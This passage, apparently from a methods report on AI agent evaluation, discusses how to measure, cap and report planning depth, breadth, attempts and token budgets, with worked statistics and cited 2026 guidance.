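| Attempts | First actions | Paths per action (depth 2 / depth 6) | Success at depth 2 | Success at depth 6 | Gain from depth |
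|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 48 / 16 | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
| 1 | 4 | 24 / 8 | 44% | 60% | 16 points |
| 4 | 2 | 12 / 4 | 46% | 48% | 2 points |
| 4 | 4 | 6 / 2 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The main effect of depth is its average gain over the four rows, which is 8 points. The deeper search gains an average of 3 points with two first actions and 13 with four, and the 10-point difference is the interaction between depth and breadth. A likely explanation is that the best first action often ranks third or fourth before the search, so a program that considers only two actions never examines it at any depth. The evaluator should report both gains, since the 8-point average doesn't match the gain at either breadth.

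Depth also appears to help less with more attempts. The average gain is 10 points with one attempt and 6 with four. Several attempts may partly replace lookahead, as sampling sometimes does. But with four attempts, the deeper search has only two to four paths per action, which may be too few to use the extra depth.

### Handling the trade-offs that equal cost creates

This ambiguity is unavoidable when total compute is held equal, because the program must simulate fewer paths if it uses more depth, breadth or attempts. Padding the combinations that use less compute with useless text would equalise the totals without giving the shallow search a fair chance.

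One remedy is to add a comparison with equal numbers of paths. With one attempt and four first actions, the six-step search runs eight paths per action. A two-step search with eight paths per action uses a third as many tokens. Suppose it succeeds 43% of the time, compared with 44% when it uses the full token budget to run 24 paths per action. The gain from depth is then 17 points with equal paths and 16 with equal tokens, so the six-step search's smaller number of paths hardly affected the equal-token comparison. The equal-token comparison shows whether depth is a good use of tokens, while the equal-path comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of depth alone. It still doesn't fully isolate that effect, because eight paths cover less of a six-step tree than of a two-step one.

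The evaluator can also repeat the four-attempt tests with four times the budget, so that each attempt has as many paths as the single attempt had originally. If the gain from depth rises from 6 points to about 10, the original four-attempt search had too few paths per attempt. If it stays near 6, extra attempts are probably providing some of the benefit that lookahead would otherwise provide.

Evaluators need repeated runs because the same settings can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose an evaluator runs every combination five times on each of 200 tasks, then averages each task's gain from depth over the four rows. If these 200 gains have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the main effect is 30/√200, or 2.1 points, and the 95% interval is about 4 to 12 points.

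The interaction is harder to estimate because it is the difference between two gains, each estimated from half the data. If the errors in those gains are independent and equally large, the interaction's standard error is 4.2 points, twice that of the main effect, and its interval runs from about 2 to 18 points. The evaluator would need four times as many tasks to estimate the interaction as precisely as the main effect. Since the original design already uses up to 7.7 billion weighted tokens, there is a strong practical argument for keeping such experiments out of routine evaluations.

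Treating all 8,000 runs as independent would make the intervals too narrow, since five runs on one task give less information about other tasks than five runs on five tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends explicit statistical modelling and demonstrates generalized linear mixed models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A mixed model can estimate the effect of depth while allowing some tasks to be harder than others. An interaction may look different if the model uses odds instead of percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% is twice as large in percentage points as a rise from 90% to 95%, but it multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, while the rise from 90% to 95% multiplies them by 2.1.

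With an open-weight reasoning model, the evaluator can only request a planning depth, so the same design should instead compare results by requested depth and separately report how far ahead the model looked. Grouping runs by observed depth could be misleading. If the model looks further ahead on difficult tasks, its deepest runs will fail more often even if the extra depth helps.

### What a report should state

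A report that includes the following details would let readers judge whether two systems had similar opportunities to plan.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Where planning occurs | In an external program, a written trace or internal activations, and which of these the evaluator could observe |
| Depth allowed | The cap, if there is one, and what counts as a step |
| Depth observed | The average and the maximum, how the evaluator measured them, and the likely error |
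| Breadth | How many first actions the system could consider and how many it did consider |
| Attempts | How many complete attempts the system made at each task |
| Selection rule | Who or what chose the final answer, and with what information |
| Feedback | What the system learned after each action or submission |
| Token budget | The limit, the average use and any weights for different kinds of token |
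| Replanning interval | How many actions the system carried out before planning again |

Evaluations should report allowed and observed depth separately because a search may rarely reach its cap. If 90 simulations stop after two steps and 10 continue for twelve, the maximum depth is twelve but the average is three. If evaluators cannot observe depth, they should report it as unknown rather than infer a number from the effort setting.

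Several publications from 2026 already cover parts of this list. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting the reasoning effort and documenting the number of trials and how their scores are combined. Its guidance does not fully cover agents, which raise further questions of method. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for agents that includes the reasoning budget, retries, verifiers, repeated trials and costs, but does not name planning depth. The paper also recommends giving a group of agents the same total budget as the strong single agent it is compared with.

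In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), a French-language news report, describes an example in the draft that limits an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens. According to the report, NIST also asks evaluators in the draft to document reasoning effort.

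Individual evaluations also report some of these items. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of scientific work by AI agents, gives agents 20 execution steps in its first two levels and discloses that the budgets for GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra did not strictly match those of earlier models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* records how many turns each agent used and how often it reached the limit. Both papers count actions the agent carried out, so neither measures planning depth.

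Older reports often omit even simpler facts. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored cost reporting as absent for the agent benchmark AgentBench because its paper gave the number of model calls but no token count or price. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that no recent model report fully described how the developer elicited the model's chemical and biological capabilities. To improve their reports, evaluators should probably start with budgets, attempts and selection rules, which they can take from existing logs.

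### Objections to measuring and capping depth

Estimates of planning depth from a language-model judge are noisy. In the validation by Chen and colleagues, the judge found 97.3% of the hand-labelled moves at depth one but 83.7% at depth four. Simpler software did worse because it could not distinguish moves the model was considering from descriptions of the board. It found 18.1 positions per trace, while the human annotator found 6.3 considered moves.

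The best reply is that evaluators can measure this noise and that much of it averages out. The judge counted 158 moves at depth three or beyond, compared with 164 in the human labels. An average over many traces can therefore be useful even when individual trees contain mistakes. Random errors still make any link between depth and success look weaker than it is. The validation also covers only one game, so an evaluator who moves to another task has to label new traces by hand.

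A more serious objection is that the planning depth in a model's written reasoning may not affect its choice. In four-in-a-row, models usually kept the same move after Chen and colleagues deleted the longer lines about that move. If an evaluator reports a depth of six for such a model, readers may credit it with foresight it does not use, or worry about a danger that does not exist. This objection does not apply to a search program that chooses its action from the values at the end of the search. For reasoning models, the best reply is to label the number "written depth" and test whether the deeper text matters, preferably by resampling the trace. Without that test, written depth is weak evidence about the decision.

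Depth caps may also make a model behave unnaturally. If a model that normally looks five steps ahead is told to stop at two, its score may fall partly because the instruction is unfamiliar. An evaluator can check for this by adding tasks in which the first step alone reveals the right action. If the cap lowers scores on those tasks too, something besides lost lookahead must be contributing. The evaluator should also test the system at its normal setting, which is closer to what users will experience.

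Publishing the details could help attackers, for instance by showing that a system becomes dangerous at a depth of eight. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours as much transparency as possible, including about the system's settings and the limits of the results, but notes that too much detail can carry risks. An evaluator could publish the range of depths tested and give the exact setting only to the developer and the responsible government body.
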